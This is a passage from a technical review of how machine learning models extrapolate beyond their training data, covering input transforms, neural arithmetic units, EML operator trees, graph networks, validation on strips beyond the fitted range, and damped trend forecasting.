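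Re = ρvd/μ and C = F / (½ρv²A),

where A is the area of the ball's cross-section. Re is the Reynolds number and C is the drag coefficient.

In water, ρ/μ is about a million in standard units, so the training data cover Reynolds numbers from 2,500 to 40,000. If the oil has a density of 900 kg/m³ and a viscosity of 0.1 Pa·s, the large ball has a Reynolds number of 18,000. That is inside the range and equal to the value for a 1 cm ball moving through water at 1.8 m/s. If the drag coefficient there is 0.45, the back-transform gives

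F = 0.45 × ½ × 900 × 2² × 0.785 ≈ 640 newtons.

No force in the training data exceeds about 0.3 newtons.

The same large ball moving through water at 2 m/s has a Reynolds number of two million, far outside the range. The drag coefficient of a smooth ball drops sharply at a Reynolds number of around 300,000, when the flow near its surface becomes turbulent, so using 0.45 would greatly overestimate the force.

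Removing units is neither necessary nor sufficient for bringing inputs back into range. Specific humidity is already dimensionless (kilograms per kilogram), but its range expands with warming. Buoyancy has units of acceleration, but it changes much less with warming. Beucler and colleagues distinguish their method from dimensional analysis for this reason.

### Known points plus known differences

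Another approach describes a new input as a known point, the anchor, plus a difference that also occurs in the training data. Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, credit this idea to a 2023 paper by Netanyahu and colleagues and write it as

prediction(x) = Ψ(f(x′), x − x′),

where x′ is the anchor and Ψ is a network trained on pairs of known points.

Suppose the data cover x² from 1 to 2 and we want the value at 2.5. We can take 2 as the anchor and add 0.5. Both numbers occur in training, since 0.5 also separates 1 from 1.5, but they never occur together. The model must therefore handle a new combination, which an ordinary network may get wrong. Netanyahu and colleagues use a restricted form that combines features of the anchor with features of the difference by multiplication. The square fits this form:

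(x′ + d)² = x′² + 2x′d + d².

Each term is the product of a factor that depends only on the anchor and a factor that depends only on the difference d. If a few such terms are enough, the combinations of anchor and difference in the training data can determine the missing combinations.

Training inputs between 1 and 2 differ by at most 1, so the largest input that equals an anchor plus a difference seen in training is 3. Predicting at x = 10 from an anchor of 2 would require a difference of 8, which never occurs in training.

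Ousherovitch and Wang extend the method from single points to whole functions. In their example, a gunner has recorded trajectories for launch speeds from 30 to 60 and needs one for 65. The network trains on pairs of recorded trajectories, learning to predict one from the other and the difference in speed. To predict the trajectory at 65, it starts from the one at 60, the anchor, and applies a difference of 5. Without air resistance, this increase in speed makes the shot travel 17% farther, whereas going from 30 to 35 makes it travel 36% farther. The network must therefore learn how the effect of a difference depends on the anchor.

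They report that the method extrapolates substantially better than existing ones. They also stress that it isn't universal, because it only works when a kind of change that occurs in training can turn a known function into the new one.

### Binary digits as inputs

In *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values*, Powell, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues (2025) rescale each input to between 0 and 1 and feed its binary digits to the network. For example, 0.8125 becomes 1, 1, 0, 1, because it equals 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/16. Each digit of a new input is still 0 or 1, however large the input is within this scale.

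They trained networks on about 7,000 points below 0.7 and tested them from 0.7 to 1. For comparison, they used a fixed set of sines and cosines whose frequencies double from one pair to the next. Neither encoding requires knowing the target's period. The table gives the median out-of-range error over five runs with 16 digits or 16 frequencies. A model that always predicted the target's mean would have an error of 1.

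| Wave | 24 cycles, binary | 24 cycles, sines | 22.6 cycles, binary | 22.6 cycles, sines | 17 cycles, binary | 17 cycles, sines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sine | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.018 | 0.972 | 0.293 | 0.353 |
| triangle | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.285 | 1.150 | 1.204 | 0.599 |
| sawtooth | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.058 | 0.980 | 0.897 | 0.890 |
| square | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.076 | 0.875 | 0.194 | 1.108 |

The cycle counts are for the whole scale from 0 to 1. Even counts are easy because adding 0.5 to an input changes only its first binary digit. A network that ignored that digit would repeat its predictions from half the scale earlier, and these would be correct if half the scale contained a whole number of cycles. With 22.6 cycles, repeating them would give an error of 1.66 on the sine. The binary network's error was 0.018, so its accuracy needs another explanation, which Powell and colleagues don't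 have.

As with anchors and differences, the training data includes every value of each digit but not every combination of digits. The first two binary digits are both 1 only for inputs of 0.75 or more, and no training input is that large.

The scale also limits how far ahead the model can predict. The first binary digit is always 0 below 0.5, so the training data must extend past that point. When they stopped at 0.5, the error on the sine with 22.6 cycles was 1.65. The scale ends at 1, so predictions can never reach twice the largest training input. Powell and colleagues recommend training up to at least 0.7, which allows predictions up to 43% beyond the largest training input. For instance, with ten years of data, dividing time by twelve years leaves room for a two-year forecast.

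Their networks that received plain numbers are a weak baseline because they had errors of about 1 on most waves, even inside the training range. All the targets were artificial and exactly periodic, so the results provide no evidence about growing quantities. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that classical methods can extend a periodic signal by fitting sine waves directly.

### What has to be right

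Aguilar and colleagues name three conditions for success: the transform must match the target, the model must be able to express what remains, and the training data must cover the transformed space well enough. They tested these conditions on targets with several periodic inputs, treated as angles on a torus (a doughnut-shaped surface) for two inputs and on its higher-dimensional equivalents for more. Training inputs covered one cycle of each angle, and test inputs came from the next cycle. In most tests, the target was 0.65 times the average of the inputs' sines plus 0.35 times their product.

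The first test had two inputs and used sines and cosines with a slightly wrong frequency. Errors are root-mean-square, and always predicting the mean would give an error of 0.369.

| Frequency supplied (correct value 1) | In-range error | Out-of-range error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.004 | 0.258 |
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.130 |
| 0.98 | 0.006 | 0.052 |
| 1.00 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 1.05 | 0.028 | 0.144 |
| 1.10 | 0.071 | 0.298 |
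| no transform | 0.012 | 0.554 |

A frequency 10% too low was still much better than no transform, but the mistake did not show up in the in-range error. A frequency that is too high does raise the in-range error, because the coordinates complete their circle before the training range ends. At a frequency of 1.10, the inputs 0 and 5.71 receive the same coordinates although their sines are 0 and −0.54. At 0.90, no two training inputs share the same coordinates, so the network can fit them all.

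These tests went only one cycle beyond the data. At a frequency of 0.90, the predictions drift out of phase by 40 degrees per cycle, so they would be off by half a cycle after four or five cycles. At 0.98, this would take about 25 cycles.

Transforming only some of the inputs was worse than transforming none. With four inputs, the out-of-range error was 0.353 with none transformed, 0.503 with one, 0.599 with two, 0.535 with three, and 0.009 with all four. Aguilar and colleagues attribute this to the product in the target, which ties the inputs together. Beucler and colleagues saw something similar in their climate work, where replacing temperature alone at first seemed to make predictions worse, and its benefit appeared only once they had replaced humidity too.

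Comparing the transformed inputs inside and outside the training range partly tests a transformation, and it requires no target values. Aguilar and colleagues made this comparison on microscope images of tissue from several hospitals, which stain their samples differently. At first, 29% of images from a new hospital fell within the region containing 95% of the training colours. After a correction based on how dyes absorb light, 95% did. A network's score for detecting tumours in that hospital's images rose from 0.75 to 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But matching distributions don't guarantee the best predictions. Beucler and colleagues found that dividing the latent heat flux by humidity made its distributions match slightly better across climates than dividing by the saturation deficit, but gave less accurate predictions.

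Covering the input range takes many more examples as the number of inputs grows. When the target was the product of four sines, the network had an out-of-range R² of −0.78 with 81 examples, 0.66 with 256 and 0.99 with 625. Aguilar and colleagues put the threshold at about 4^d examples for d inputs, which is 65,536 for eight inputs. With that many examples, the R² was only 0.86.

Their results suggest that some of the failures they present as a limit on what the network can express come from too little data instead. With 256 examples of the four-sine product, R² was 0.66 both inside and outside the range, and the same network succeeded once it had more data. They also write that out-of-range accuracy can collapse even when the in-range R² is close to 1, but with the exact transform the two errors should agree, because each test input has the same coordinates as some point inside the training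 range. An ordinary held-out test can therefore reveal that the data are too sparse, although it can miss a wrong frequency.

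## Networks with logarithm and exponential operations built in

The transforms described so far require the modeller to choose them before training. Another approach builds logarithms and exponentials into the network and lets training decide where to use them. It relies on the identity

exp(w₁·log x₁ + w₂·log x₂) = x₁^w₁ · x₂^w₂,

which holds for positive inputs and natural logs. Every network unit already computes a weighted sum. If the unit takes logs before adding and exponentiates afterwards, it computes a product of powers instead. Weights of 1 and 1 multiply the inputs, weights of 1 and −1 divide the first by the second, and a single weight of 0.5 takes a square root. With the right weights, the answer is correct for positive inputs of any size.

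A least-squares line fitted to logged data can also represent a product of powers, but not a sum such as x² + 3x, which isn't straight on log scales. A network can represent such a sum by computing the powers in one layer and adding them in the next.

### The Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit

Trask and colleagues, who ran the identity test described earlier, designed a unit that can either add or multiply. It computes

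- a = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …
- m = exp(w₁·log(|x₁| + ε) + w₂·log(|x₂| + ε) + …)
- g = σ(G₁x₁ + G₂x₂ + …)
- y = g·a + (1 − g)·m.

Here a is the result of the adding path, m the result of the multiplying path, and y the output. The gate g mixes the two paths and lies between 0 and 1 because it uses the sigmoid σ. The tiny constant ε avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Both paths share the weights w, and each weight is tanh(u)·σ(v), where training adjusts u and v. This product always lies between −1 and 1 and tends to settle near −1, 0 or 1, which biases the unit toward subtracting, ignoring or adding an input rather than rescaling it.

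For inputs of 3 and 4 with both weights at 1, the adding path gives 7 and the multiplying path gives exp(1.099 + 1.386) = exp(2.485) = 12. If g is close to 0, the output is close to 12. With the same weights, the multiplying path gives 120,000 for inputs of 300 and 400. Squaring a number takes two layers, because no weight can reach 2. The first layer makes two copies of the number, and the second multiplies them.

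Trask and colleagues tested the unit on lists of numbers. The network had to sum two fixed parts of the list, giving a and b, and then combine the two sums. The table gives errors outside the training range, scaled so that an untrained network's error is 100.

| Target | a + b | a − b | a × b | a / b | a² | √a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| best ordinary network | 42.6 | 29.0 | 10.1 | 37.2 | 47.0 | 10.3 |
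| linear network | 0.0 | 0.0 | 29.5 | 52.3 | 25.1 | 20.0 |
| arithmetic logic unit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Inside the training range, the ordinary network never scored worse than 4.2. The new unit failed at division when it received the numbers one at a time, with an error above 999. Trask and colleagues explain that a very small denominator magnifies any inaccuracy.

They also trained networks to add up series of ten handwritten digits and tested them on series of 1,000, whose sums are around 4,500. The average error was 249 with the full unit and 57 with only the adding path. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network, had an average error of 8,812, which is worse than always answering zero.

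### How often training succeeds

A low average error is not enough to tell whether a network has learned exact multiplication or an approximation, or whether another random start would have worked as well. *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance* (Madsen and Johansen, 2019) therefore counts how many training runs found an essentially exact solution.

Each of their examples contained 100 numbers, between 1 and 2 in training and between 2 and 6 in the test. As in the original task, the network had to find two sums, here of 25 numbers each, and combine them. A run succeeded if its test error was no larger than that of a solution that performs the operation exactly but has an error of 0.00001 in each weight used for the sums. For multiplication, this allows an error of at most about 0.01%.

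The table gives success rates over 100 random starts. The second column is for networks that contained only the paths they needed and no gates.

| Operation | Arithmetic logic unit | Needed paths only | Linear network |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| a − b | 14% | 100% | 7% |
| a × b | 0% | 31% | – |
| a / b | 0% | 0% | – |

With 100 runs, an observed rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 4%. The successful multiplication runs averaged about three million training steps.

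These rates are consistent with the earlier scores of 0.0, which only mean that the error was less than 0.05% of an untrained network's. The success criterion is strict enough to reject useful models. For instance, a linear network can represent subtraction exactly, so many of its failures were probably near misses. But the success rate on addition was 14% with the gate and 100% for the adding path alone, which suggests that the gate caused the failures.

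### Lost signs and unstable logarithms

*Neural Power Units* (Heim, Pevný and Šmídl, 2020) attributes the unit's fragile training to both the gate and the logarithm. Taking the log of |x| also discards the sign, so the multiplying path returns 12 instead of −12 for −3 × 4. The gate has no constant term, so reversing the sign of every input changes g to 1 − g. A unit that correctly multiplies 3 and 4 will therefore add −3 and −4, returning about −7 instead of 12.

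Inputs near zero make training unstable, especially in division. At x = 0.001, the slope of 1/x is minus one million, so a small change in an earlier layer can produce a large change in the output.

Schlör and colleagues proposed an improved unit in 2020. It uses separate weights for the two paths, restores lost signs, limits the size of weights and gradients, and restarts from new random weights when training stalls. Heim and colleagues found it only slightly better than the original and much more complicated.

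Madsen and Johansen removed the logarithm instead. Their Neural Multiplication Unit computes

y = (m₁x₁ + 1 − m₁) · (m₂x₂ + 1 − m₂) · …,

where each weight m lies between 0 and 1. An input with m = 1 contributes its own value, and an input with m = 0 contributes a factor of 1, which changes nothing. Negative numbers and zeros cause no difficulty. A companion, the Neural Addition Unit, computes a weighted sum with weights between −1 and 1. During training, a penalty pushes the weights of both units towards whole numbers. According to Heim and colleagues, these units succeed much more often than the original, but they can't divide.

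Slightly wrong weights also cause smaller errors in the multiplication unit than in the log-based unit. If both weights are 0.99 instead of 1, the log-based unit's result for 3 × 4 is 2.5% too low and the multiplication unit's is 1.4% too low. For 300 × 400, the errors are 11% and 2%. The log-based unit uses the weights as exponents, so its percentage error keeps growing as the inputs grow. In the multiplication unit, a wrong weight only changes the result by a constant factor when the inputs are large.

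### Neural Power Units

Heim and colleagues kept the logarithm so that their unit could also divide and take roots. With real weights and no gate, it computes

y = exp(w₁·log|x₁| + w₂·log|x₂| + …) · cos(π·(w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + …)),

where k is 1 for a negative input and 0 otherwise. (The tiny constant inside the logarithm is left out here.) For −3 × 4, the first factor is 12 and the second is cos π = −1, so the result is −12. For −3 × −4, the second factor is cos 2π = 1. The formula comes from complex numbers, in which log(−3) = log 3 + iπ, and the unit returns the real part of the result. The full version allows complex weights, which improve training but make the learned formula harder to read.

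One irrelevant input close to zero can also spoil a product. An input of 0.01 with a leftover weight of 0.5 turns 12 into 1.2. Such an input can also make the gradient for the other weights vanish, so training can't correct them. To prevent this, Heim and colleagues replace |x| with g·|x| + 1 − g, where each input has its own learned gate g. When g = 0, the input contributes a factor of 1.

Their unit matched the Neural Multiplication Unit's extrapolation errors on multiplication and did better than the original arithmetic logic unit on division and square roots. They also fitted a simulated epidemic in which the rate of new infections was proportional to I^0.5 · S^0.5, where I is the number of infectious people and S the number who can still catch the disease. Most runs of the version with real weights failed to converge, but the best one found exponents of 0.62 for I and 0.57 for S. Even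 an exponent that is 0.12 too high makes the predicted infection rate 32% too high after a further tenfold rise in I.

### The Equation Learner

If a modeller suspects that other functions besides products are involved, the network can include several at once. *Hardware-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Networks with the Exp-Minus-Log Operator* (Ipek, 2026) describes the Equation Learner, which Martius and Lampert introduced in 2016. Its layers mix different operations, such as the identity, sine, cosine and multiplication. A Lasso-like penalty sets many weights to zero, which ideally leaves a short formula. For x², one multiplication unit receives x twice, and the result is correct at any distance from the training data.

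The operations available to a network limit which functions it can extrapolate. No finite combination of sums, products, sines and cosines grows faster than a polynomial, so a network with only these operations could approximate 4^(x−1) between 1 and 2 but would fall far below it at larger x.

Ipek notes that adding division and logarithms introduces points where the output is undefined. A fitted term such as 1/(x − 5) is harmless between 1 and 2 but becomes infinite at x = 5. Ramlan, Kronberger and colleagues (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?*, report the same danger in genetic programming, which searches for formulas by repeatedly altering and recombining candidates. These formulas can give extreme predictions outside the training range unless the search is constrained, for example by requiring that the target never falls.

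### Shortest paths and other graph tasks

Xu and colleagues treat units with built-in logarithms and exponentials as one case of a broader principle. They propose that a network can extrapolate if its design or its inputs already contain the nonlinear steps of the task, because the trained parts then only have to learn linear functions. ReLU networks can extrapolate linear functions correctly if the training data cover enough directions.

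Their main example is finding the shortest route through a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by links of known length. The Bellman–Ford algorithm repeatedly updates each node's distance from the start:

distance(u) = minimum over neighbours v of [distance(v) + length(v, u)].

Suppose a node has two neighbours, at distances 3 and 5 from the start, joined to it by links of length 4 and 1. The two routes to the node have lengths 7 and 6, and its distance is the shorter one, 6. If every length becomes ten times larger, the same rule gives 60.

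A graph network updates each node from its neighbours, using a small trained network to process each link. The usual design adds up the results, so to find shortest paths, the trained network would have to learn a nonlinear function, which a ReLU network cannot extrapolate beyond its training data. If the design takes the minimum instead, the trained network only has to learn to add the neighbour's distance to the link's length.

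Xu and colleagues tested both designs on graphs with unfamiliar sizes, structures and link lengths. The design with the minimum extrapolated much better. The same was true of a design with the maximum when the task was to find the largest number of links at any node. For that task, they also proved that the usual summing design does not extrapolate well in an idealized setting where all nodes have identical features.

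The training graphs still had to be varied. If every graph is a ring, for example, every node has exactly two links, so the network can't learn how the answer changes with the number of links. In the experiments, errors were higher after training on rings or ladders than on trees or general graphs. For shortest paths, training graphs with very few or very many links gave the worst results.

The nonlinear step can also be built into the inputs. To predict the motion of objects under gravity, Xu and colleagues gave the network an extra input for each pair of objects, equal to the mass of one object times the vector between them, divided by the cube of their distance. The network already received the masses and positions, so this added no information, but it made the remaining task nearly linear, and predictions improved for masses and distances outside the training range.

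In all three tasks, building in the right operation made much less difference inside the training range than outside it.

### One operator for many formulas

Odrzywołek (2026), in *All elementary functions from a single operator*, avoids the choice of operations by building every formula from one:

eml(x, y) = exp(x) − ln(y).

Together with the number 1, this operator can reproduce all the functions of a scientific calculator. Odrzywołek found it through a computer search and compares it to the NAND gate, from which engineers can build any digital circuit. The exponential takes one step, because ln 1 = 0:

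eml(x, 1) = exp(x).

The natural logarithm takes three:

1. eml(1, x) = e − ln x.
2. Putting that result first and 1 second gives exp(e − ln x) = e^e/x.
3. Putting 1 first and e^e/x second gives e − (e − ln x) = ln x.

For x = 2, the three results are 2.025, 7.577 and 0.693, which is ln 2. Subtraction follows from the logarithm and exponential, since eml(ln x, exp(y)) = x − y. Computing sines and cosines requires complex numbers in the intermediate steps, even though the inputs and the final result are real.

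Each formula is a tree. The final eml sits at the top, its two inputs may be further eml operations, and the lowest ones receive variables or the number 1. To learn a formula from data, Odrzywołek starts with a full tree of fixed depth and lets each input be a mixture

α·1 + β·x + γ·f,

where f is the result of the eml operation below. The three weights are positive and add up to 1. Gradient descent first fits these mixtures to the data. A second phase pushes every weight towards 0 or 1, and rounding then leaves an exact formula.

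In a first test, a tree of depth 3 recovered ln x, so its predictions remained correct outside the training range. Over more than 1,000 further runs, the chance of recovering the target formula from random starting weights fell quickly with depth:

| Depth of the tree | 2 | 3–4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recovery | 100% | about 25% | under 1% | 0 of 448 runs |

Odrzywołek's tree for multiplying two numbers has depth 8, so even simple multiplication needs a tree deeper than those on which this method has worked. Correct weights exist for the deeper trees. When training started from those weights with random noise added, it recovered them every time, even at depths 5 and 6.

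### Recovery depends on the layout of the tree

Gupta and LaGrow (2026), in *Architecture-Induced Recoverability Bias in Differentiable Symbolic Regression*, tested how recovery depends on where the variables can enter a tree. All their trees had depth 3. In one layout, x could enter at every level but y only at the bottom. In another, both variables could enter only at the bottom. The table gives recovery rates for two of their targets, here in simplified form:

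| Target | x at every level | Both only at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| e^e/(e^y − ln x) | 100% | 17% |
| e − e^x + ln y | 0% | 99.6% |

The first layout can express every formula that the second can, so its failure on the second target comes from training. The layouts also used different methods for choosing starting weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of layout. On a target built from a related operator, switching the second layout to the first layout's starting method reduced its recovery from 84% to zero.

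Gupta and LaGrow suggest that the slopes of eml explain part of the pattern. The slope with respect to the first input is exp(x), which grows quickly with x, and the slope with respect to the second is −1/y, which shrinks toward zero as y grows. Training signals therefore become stronger along some routes through the tree and weaker along others. The evidence is a correlation, and one target with a weak route still reached 100%.

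None of the 3,776 trials recovered a balanced tree, in which both inputs of the top operation are eml results of equal depth. The recovered targets were chains, in which each operation above the lowest has one input equal to 1. Most formulas are not chains, because they combine two quantities that each need some calculation.

Before rounding, 77% of the 5,376 runs fitted the training data well. Only 32% still did after rounding, and all of those were exact. A close fit before rounding was therefore weak evidence that training had found the formula.

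Gupta and LaGrow also trained several layouts and kept the formula with the lowest error on held-out points. On three test targets, this raised recovery to 50%, from 34% for the only layout tried on all three. However, both variables ran from 0.5 to 5 in the held-out points but only from 1 to 3 in the training data, so about 80% of the held-out points lay outside the training range, where a modeller usually has no data.

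A later review of this work, *Diversity of EML-type operators* (Odrzywołek, 2026), reports that Gupta and LaGrow did more than 12,000 training runs in total, and concludes that the limiting factor is optimization, not what the trees can express. Odrzywołek proposes a network whose units compute e^z + ln z and whose layers can also divide, which is enough to reproduce exp and ln separately. Whether such a network trains well is still unknown.

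Ipek instead suggests attaching a shallow eml tree to the end of an ordinary network. This would leave most of the training to the ordinary part. But outside the training range, that part's output would still level off or continue in a straight line, so the tree would receive the wrong inputs.

### Why universal approximation does not help

Germany, Abdo and Bakarji (2026), in *EML Trees Are Universal Approximators*, prove that a generalized eml tree can approximate any sufficiently smooth function as closely as we like. Each operation in their version has six adjustable parameters:

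a·exp(bx + c) + d·ln(ey + f).

The proof divides the region into small cubes, approximates the function by a polynomial in each, and blends the polynomials with smooth switches made from tanh. Eml operations can reproduce both the polynomials and the switches exactly.

The theorem covers inputs between 0 and 1. Like the corresponding theorem for ordinary networks, it places no limit on the error outside that region.

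Germany and colleagues also trained such trees on noise-free data. At depth 4, the error was below 1% on four of five test functions. They then checked whether a smaller tree's parameters could be rounded to whole numbers between −2 and 2 without spoiling the fit. At most 7 of the 42 parameters could, and no operation became fully exact, so the trees had approximated the functions without finding their formulas.

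For one target, x³ − x between −1.5 and 1.5, they print all 42 parameters, so we can calculate what the fitted tree predicts elsewhere:

| x | −3 | −1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x³ − x | −24 | −1.88 | 0 | 1.88 | 6 | 24 | 990 |
| fitted tree | −4.0 | −1.90 | −0.01 | 1.86 | 5.2 | 13 | 30 |

The in-range error is 0.7%, but the prediction is 45% too low at x = 3 and 97% too low at x = 10. At x = 3, one of the lowest operations already returns about 1,900. Logarithms higher in the network compress this output to roughly linear growth. The prediction then levels off near 30 because Germany and colleagues added a small constant to keep the logarithms' inputs away from zero.

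### When exponentials are nested

Nested exponentials have the opposite effect when no logarithm follows them. Suppose the true function is exp(exp(x)), the training data cover x from 0 to 1, and training finds exp(exp(1.01x)). The table shows how far the prediction exceeds the true value, with a single exponential for comparison.

| x | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(1.01x) instead of exp(x) | 1% | 3% | 5% |
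| exp(exp(1.01x)) instead of exp(exp(x)) | 2.8% | 84% | about 2,000 times too high |

The inner exponential turns a small error in the weight into an error of 7.6 at x = 5, and the outer one turns that into an error of a factor of e^7.6 in the output. Nested exponentials also disrupt training, because their values can exceed the largest number the computer can store. Odrzywołek had to limit the inputs and outputs of the exponentials to prevent this.

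Rounding 1.01 to 1 would remove the error completely, which is the main advantage of recovering a formula over fitting a curve. In the running example, noise gives the fitted exponent of x² a standard deviation of about 0.053, so rounding to the nearest whole number would almost always return exactly 2. But rounding to whole numbers would be wrong for the exponent of 1.5 in Kepler's law or 0.5 in the simulated epidemic. Rounding also can't correct a formula of the wrong form. Eml trees can express both x² and 4^(x−1), and choosing between them requires data or outside knowledge.

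## Choosing a growth order and the cost of a wrong one

All the transforms and built-in operations described so far require the modeller to choose a growth order, and some wrong choices can produce larger errors than others. If the target is positive, a prediction between zero and the true value is off by at most 100%, but the percentage error of a prediction that grows too fast has no upper limit.

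In the running example, repeating the last training value, 4, gives an error of about 90% between x = 2 and x = 10. Predicting the exponential 4^(x−1), which equals x² at both ends of the training range, gives an error of about 57,000%, because the exponential averages about 23,600 over the same interval and x² averages 41.3. If the exponential is the true function and the model predicts x², the error is only 99.8%.

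Aguilar and colleagues measured the same asymmetry. They fitted a least-squares line to the log of the noisy x² targets but left x untransformed, which amounts to assuming exponential growth. The in-range error was 3.2%, compared with 1.0% when they took logs of both x and the targets. The out-of-range error was far above 9,999%, the highest figure they print.

Errors can be equally large on real data. When Aguilar and colleagues allowed squares and products of the inputs in the planet fit that left the star's mass untransformed, the in-range error fell from 7.6% to 5.3%, but the out-of-range error rose from 14.1% to far above 9,999%.

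A wrong transform does this much damage only if the model continues the transformed trend beyond the training data. The tanh network's predictions levelled off there on every scale, so its error on x² was 78.5% with the wrong transform and 83.3% with the right one.

### When caution costs more

Part of the asymmetry comes from measuring error relative to the true value. At x = 10, x² and the exponential differ by 262,044, whichever is true. That difference is an error of 262,044% if the truth is x², but only 99.96% if the truth is the exponential.

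A percentage error close to 100 can hide how bad a forecast is. If an epidemic doubles every three days, cases grow 1,024-fold in 30 days. A forecast that repeats today's number would have an error of 99.9%, which looks only slightly worse than 90%, but a hospital that relied on it would be overwhelmed.

Planners can weigh the two mistakes by their costs. Suppose only two growth curves are possible, and each missing hospital bed costs nine times as much as each unused one. If the fast curve has a probability above 10%, preparing for it has the lower expected cost, so the planner should do that even if the slow curve is much more likely.

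For quantities that shrink, the asymmetry reverses. If the true value is 1/x², repeating the last training value of 1/4 gives an error of 2,400% at x = 10, while a positive prediction that falls too fast is never off by more than 100%. Measuring errors on the log scale avoids this asymmetry for both growing and shrinking quantities, because predicting double the true value then counts as the same size of error as predicting half of it.

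### Why cross-validation inside the range is weak

Cross-validation uses only data from the training range, so it is subject to the limit described earlier on telling two nearly identical curves apart.

In the sine-wave test, Aguilar and colleagues generated 200 training points between −π and 0 and fitted four forms by least squares: a sine and cosine, a straight line, and polynomials of degree 7 and 9. Over 300 draws of the data, cross-validation correctly chose the sine and cosine 81.3% of the time. It chose the degree-7 polynomial in 37 draws, the degree-9 polynomial in 19, and never the straight line, which visibly misses the curve.

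A polynomial of degree 7 can follow this half-wave to within about 0.00001, a thousandth of the noise. Cross-validation still selected the sine and cosine more often, probably because the polynomials have more coefficients, which fit some of the noise and slightly raise the held-out error. This would also explain why less noise did not help, with cross-validation staying at about 80% as the noise varied from 0.001 to 1.

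### Validating on a strip beyond the fitted data

As a remedy, Aguilar and colleagues propose testing each fitted candidate on a strip just outside the range used for fitting and choosing the one with the lowest error there. In the sine test, the strip contained 100 points between 0 and π, and this method chose the sine and cosine in all 300 draws.

They also derive a rule for the width of the strip. Suppose two candidates have a root-mean-square gap of ε inside the training range, and beyond its edge they separate by at least r for each unit of distance. On a strip of width w with evenly spread points, the root-mean-square gap is then at least r·w/√3, because the average of u² from 0 to w is w²/3. The gap on the strip is therefore at least as large as the gap inside the range if

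w ≥ √3 · ε / r.

For x² and 4^(x−1), ε is 0.187, and the gap between the curves grows at a rate of at least 4·ln 4 − 4 ≈ 1.55 beyond x = 2, so the strip should extend from 2 to at least 2.21.

This width is only a minimum. If the gap inside the range is too small to detect, an equally small gap on the strip is no more useful. The number of points and the noise matter as well, and Aguilar and colleagues combine them with the gap in a single quantity:

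t = √(number of points on the strip) × gap on the strip / noise.

The best test between two known curves then picks the right one with probability Φ(t/2).

In the main sine test, the strip was as wide as the training range, which made the choice easy. Aguilar and colleagues therefore repeated the test with narrower strips. The table shows how often the method chose the candidate with the lowest out-of-range error.

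| Strip width, % of training range | 0.6 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 10.2 | 20.4 | 40.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points on the strip | 57% | 65% | 77% | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| 100 points on the strip | 66% | 78% | 90% | 97% | 99% | 100% |

The width rule gave a minimum strip width of about 0.5% of the training range here. Strips close to that width did clearly worse than cross-validation, and even 100 points did not help until the strip was about ten times that minimum.

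The value of t predicted success much better. Across 144 combinations of width, number of points and noise, the method beat cross-validation in all 71 with t of at least 6 and in only 4 of the other 73. A test between two known curves would match cross-validation's 81.3% at t = 1.8. The threshold was higher here because the method had to choose among four forms with fitted coefficients.

A modeller with no data beyond the training range can hold back the outer part of that range for validation. In the running example, we could fit the points between 1 and 1.8 and hold back the 30 or so between 1.8 and 2. If the true function is x², an exponential fitted on the log scale is too high on this strip by about 0.36 (root-mean-square). With noise of 0.2, t is about 10, so the error there should be large enough to rule out the exponential. Cross-validation would usually choose correctly here too,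 because the two forms already have different errors within the training range.

Suppose instead that the true function is 4^(x−1) and the alternative is a fitted quadratic. The quadratic is off by only about 0.08 on the strip, so t is about 2.3 and the method would often choose wrongly. But at x = 10, a quadratic fitted to the whole training range predicts a value about 1,500 times too low.

Even a strip with a high t cannot show a change that starts beyond the strip. An S-shaped curve, for example, looks exponential until it starts to bend.

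### A diagnostic based on sparse regression

Scoring every candidate on a strip is laborious when there are many possible transforms, so Aguilar and colleagues suggest a diagnostic based on SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics). SINDy starts with a list of possible terms, such as powers and products of the transformed inputs. It fits them all by least squares, removes those with small coefficients, and repeats both steps until a short formula remains. The diagnostic is this formula's squared error outside the training range, normalized for the size of the target. In the right coordinates, a short formula should hold everywhere, so the error should be close to zero.

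These are the results for the running example and its exponential counterpart:

| True function | Logs taken of | Normalized error in range | Normalized error out of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | input and target | 0.0134 | 0.0001 |
| x² | target only | 0.0148 | 1.43 |
| x² | neither | 0.0072 | 0.44 |
| 4^(x−1) | target only | 0.0181 | 0.0001 |
| 4^(x−1) | input and target | 0.0204 | 0.31 |
| 4^(x−1) | neither | 0.0117 | 1.00 |

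For each function, the two fits with a log target have errors on the same scale, so they can be compared directly. Their in-range errors differ by only about 10%, while their out-of-range errors differ by a factor of more than 2,000.

A broader test covered eight functions and 35 combinations of function and transform. Aguilar and colleagues had labelled in advance which transforms were wrong for each function, and the diagnostic had a rank correlation of 0.82 with a transform being labelled "wrong". They warn that the labels are imperfect. For example, they labelled sin x and cos x "wrong" for the target sin 2x, but the formula had to fit the slope of sin 2x, which can be expressed using the squares of these inputs.

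The diagnostic needs target values (or slopes) from outside the training range, so it cannot replace boundary data. It also fails when the target has no short formula built from the listed terms. For tanh(5 sin x · cos 2x), the out-of-range errors for the four transforms were 0.19, 0.52, 1.00 and 1.00. None was close to zero, so the list of terms was inadequate, and the errors were not a reliable way to rank the transforms.

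### Damped trends

If the data cannot settle the growth order, a forecaster can choose a compromise that limits the damage. The best-tested compromise is the damped trend, which Gardner and McKenzie introduced in 1985 in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*. It adds a smaller change at each step:

forecast h steps ahead = level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × trend.

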